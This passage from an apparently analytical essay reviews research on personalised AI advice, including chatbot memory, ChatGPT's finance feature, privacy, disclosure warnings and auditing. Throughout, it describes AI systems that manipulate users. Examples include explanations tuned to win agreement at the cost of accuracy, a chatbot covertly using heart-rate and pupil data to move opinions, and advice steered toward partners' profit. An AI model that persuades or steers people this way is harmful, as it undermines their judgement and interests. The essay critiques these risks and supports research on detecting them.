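Most of these experiments involved a single message or conversation, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Afterwards, in a separate task, an AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept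 more of the impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had access to earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was an exploratory result. After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, perhaps because they found its knowledge of them intrusive.

### Chatbots that keep users' details

Experimenters have to collect a profile first, but popular chatbots already have one, because ChatGPT and Claude can store details about a user's background and draw on them in later answers. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a preview on 15 May that lets ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States connect their bank and investment accounts. The company extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. ChatGPT can also save "financial memories", such as a loan from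 a parent or a plan to buy a car, and use them in later conversations about money. According to OpenAI, more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT for help with their finances.

The announcement shows why people might want this. Asked for a savings plan, ChatGPT without account data gives general tips, such as eating out less. With the data, it finds that the user spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks between February and early May, and suggests a cap of $450 a month. Personal facts change the advice here, whereas in the stock experiment they changed only the argument for it.

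OpenAI also wants to work with partners such as the financial software company Intuit to let users go from a credit card recommendation to an application. Nothing in the announcement suggests that partners influence the advice. But a company that can profit from a user's decision has a reason to want her to agree, and the stock experiment suggests that she might not rate a chatbot any worse for steering her.

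### Better judgement or more agreement

Designers can use the same user profile to tailor explanations that improve people's judgement or that make them agree more. The two aims differ in what designers tell the system to maximise and what they measure afterwards. Following more correct advice raises both agreement and accuracy, but following more wrong advice raises agreement and lowers accuracy. More persuasive explanations made User A agree more often and decide less accurately. Software would keep those explanations if it learned from her agreement and drop them if it learned from her accuracy. An observer who saw only the profile and the explanations could not tell which measure the software was maximising.

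Accuracy cannot be measured when several answers are defensible, as with the three companies. A designer could instead check whether people's choices fit the goals they stated beforehand, or whether they keep their new ranking after hearing an equally well-tailored argument for a different ranking. Counting how often people agree with the advice is easier than either check, so commercial systems may end up optimising for agreement even if nobody intends to manipulate users.

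### Objections to profiling users

Even a system designed to improve its users' judgement has to collect data about them, some of it sensitive. A hospital that tests its doctors with deliberately wrong advice ends up with a record of who accepted it. The software may need that record to choose how to support each doctor, but a manager could also use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

The best reply is that hospitals already assess their doctors' skills and have good reason to know whether those doctors notice an AI's mistakes. The hospital could delete out-of-date results and prevent managers from seeing individual scores. This defence is weaker for personality. Patients depend on a radiologist's skill, but her employer has little reason to know how neurotic she is, especially when trait studies give so little evidence that knowing this would help anyone choose the right decision support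 for her.

Sensors make the privacy problem worse because people may not know what they are revealing. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with this data and 26% of those without it. In the conversations with the data, the chatbot also had instructions to adapt its tone, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Wei and colleagues argue that such systems should let users inspect how the chatbot adapts to them and offer a mode in which sensing is actually off.

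Another objection is that tailoring can deny people help. In the exercise study, the policy meant to promote learning often gave people low in need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation, but almost never did this for people high in the trait. A user in the low group could reasonably ask why a colleague gets the answer while she has to work it out. She may have good reasons for wanting a quick answer. The study's "low" group was also low only compared with the other participants. If the user is a clinician, her patients also bear the risk while she learns.

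Defenders can reply that teachers also withhold answers, and that giving everyone the same support is not neutral if some people learn less from it than others. This reply is persuasive when withholding an answer helps people learn, but new users did not reliably learn more from this policy. Designers could address much of the objection by telling people why the answer is hidden and letting them reveal it with a click.

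Systems often already have users' age and gender, which makes them tempting substitutes for better data. Okoso and colleagues warn that adjusting the tone of explanations could introduce bias or influence some groups too much, and some of their participants worried about manipulation. The strongest correlation they found between age and tone was 0.31, which is a poor basis for sorting people. If both measures follow a bell curve, only about six in ten of the older half would be among the half who respond best to a formal tone, and a system that sorted by age would give the other four a worse version.

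Ignoring age can also do harm, for instance if older users struggle with an unfamiliar interface that designers tested only on students. A fair compromise would be to use age to decide which difficulties to check for, then check users for them directly. A system could offer every user a short practice task and give more guidance to those who need it, whatever their age.

The hardest objection to answer is about who chooses the software's goal. The researchers in the exercise study decided how much weight their software gave to learning and to immediate accuracy, and participants had no say. An employer might prefer speed, and a chatbot company might prefer long conversations. Akbulut and colleagues review earlier concerns that personalised systems can shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them, and can steer people against their long-term interests.

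Every design promotes some goal, including a design that shows everyone the same recommendation. Designers of adaptive software at least have to write the goal down, so they could publish it or let users set it. But if the goal is bad, software that adapts well will advance it more effectively than a fixed screen would. Publishing the goal therefore matters more for adaptive systems, and users cannot be expected to detect a bad goal just from using the system.

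### Settings, disclosure and adapting to the case

If users choose their own support, the system does not need to infer anything about them. A person could ask for explanations alone while learning a job and switch to full recommendations on a busy day. This respects the person's goals, but people are poor judges of which support helps them. In the driving and meal experiments, participants often preferred designs that made them follow more bad advice. A sensible default that users can change would avoid hidden profiling without leaving them to choose unguided.

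Users of ChatGPT's finance feature can also view and delete financial memories, or use temporary chats that have no access to their accounts. If they disconnect an account, OpenAI says it will delete the synced data within 30 days. These controls let users limit what data ChatGPT can use, but do not show how a particular fact affected an answer. Rahman and colleagues propose that advisers state what outcome they are arguing for and whose interest it serves, and show an untailored version of the advice beside the tailored one.

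Disclosure has had mixed results, partly because researchers have measured different things. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies of pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. Even with the warnings, these advertisements remained more persuasive than untargeted ones. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade and to present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the shift in political opinions by 48% and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

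The two findings are compatible, because a warning could halve the effect of every message and still leave targeted messages ahead of generic ones. Orchinik and Rand tested only chatbots instructed to persuade. In decision support, where most of the advice may be correct, a warning could make people reject good advice as well as bad, so researchers would need to measure both. In the stock experiment, people noticed the tailoring without a warning but still moved further towards the chatbot's ranking.

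Adapting to the case alone avoids most of these objections. A system can give more help on difficult cases, or flag the ones where the AI is unsure, without knowing anything about the user's personality. This kind of adaptation may account for more than half of the accuracy gained in the exercise study. But whether to hide doubtful advice also depends on the user's skill, which a system that adapts only to the case does not consider.

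Good advice on personal finance, medicine and other decisions about someone's own life depends on facts about that person. A client's debts can change which investment suits her, whereas her extraversion mainly affects how an adviser might sell her an investment. An auditor could test a chatbot by sending it the same question with different profiles. If changing the client's income changes the chatbot's argument but never its recommendation, the chatbot is probably using her income to persuade her.
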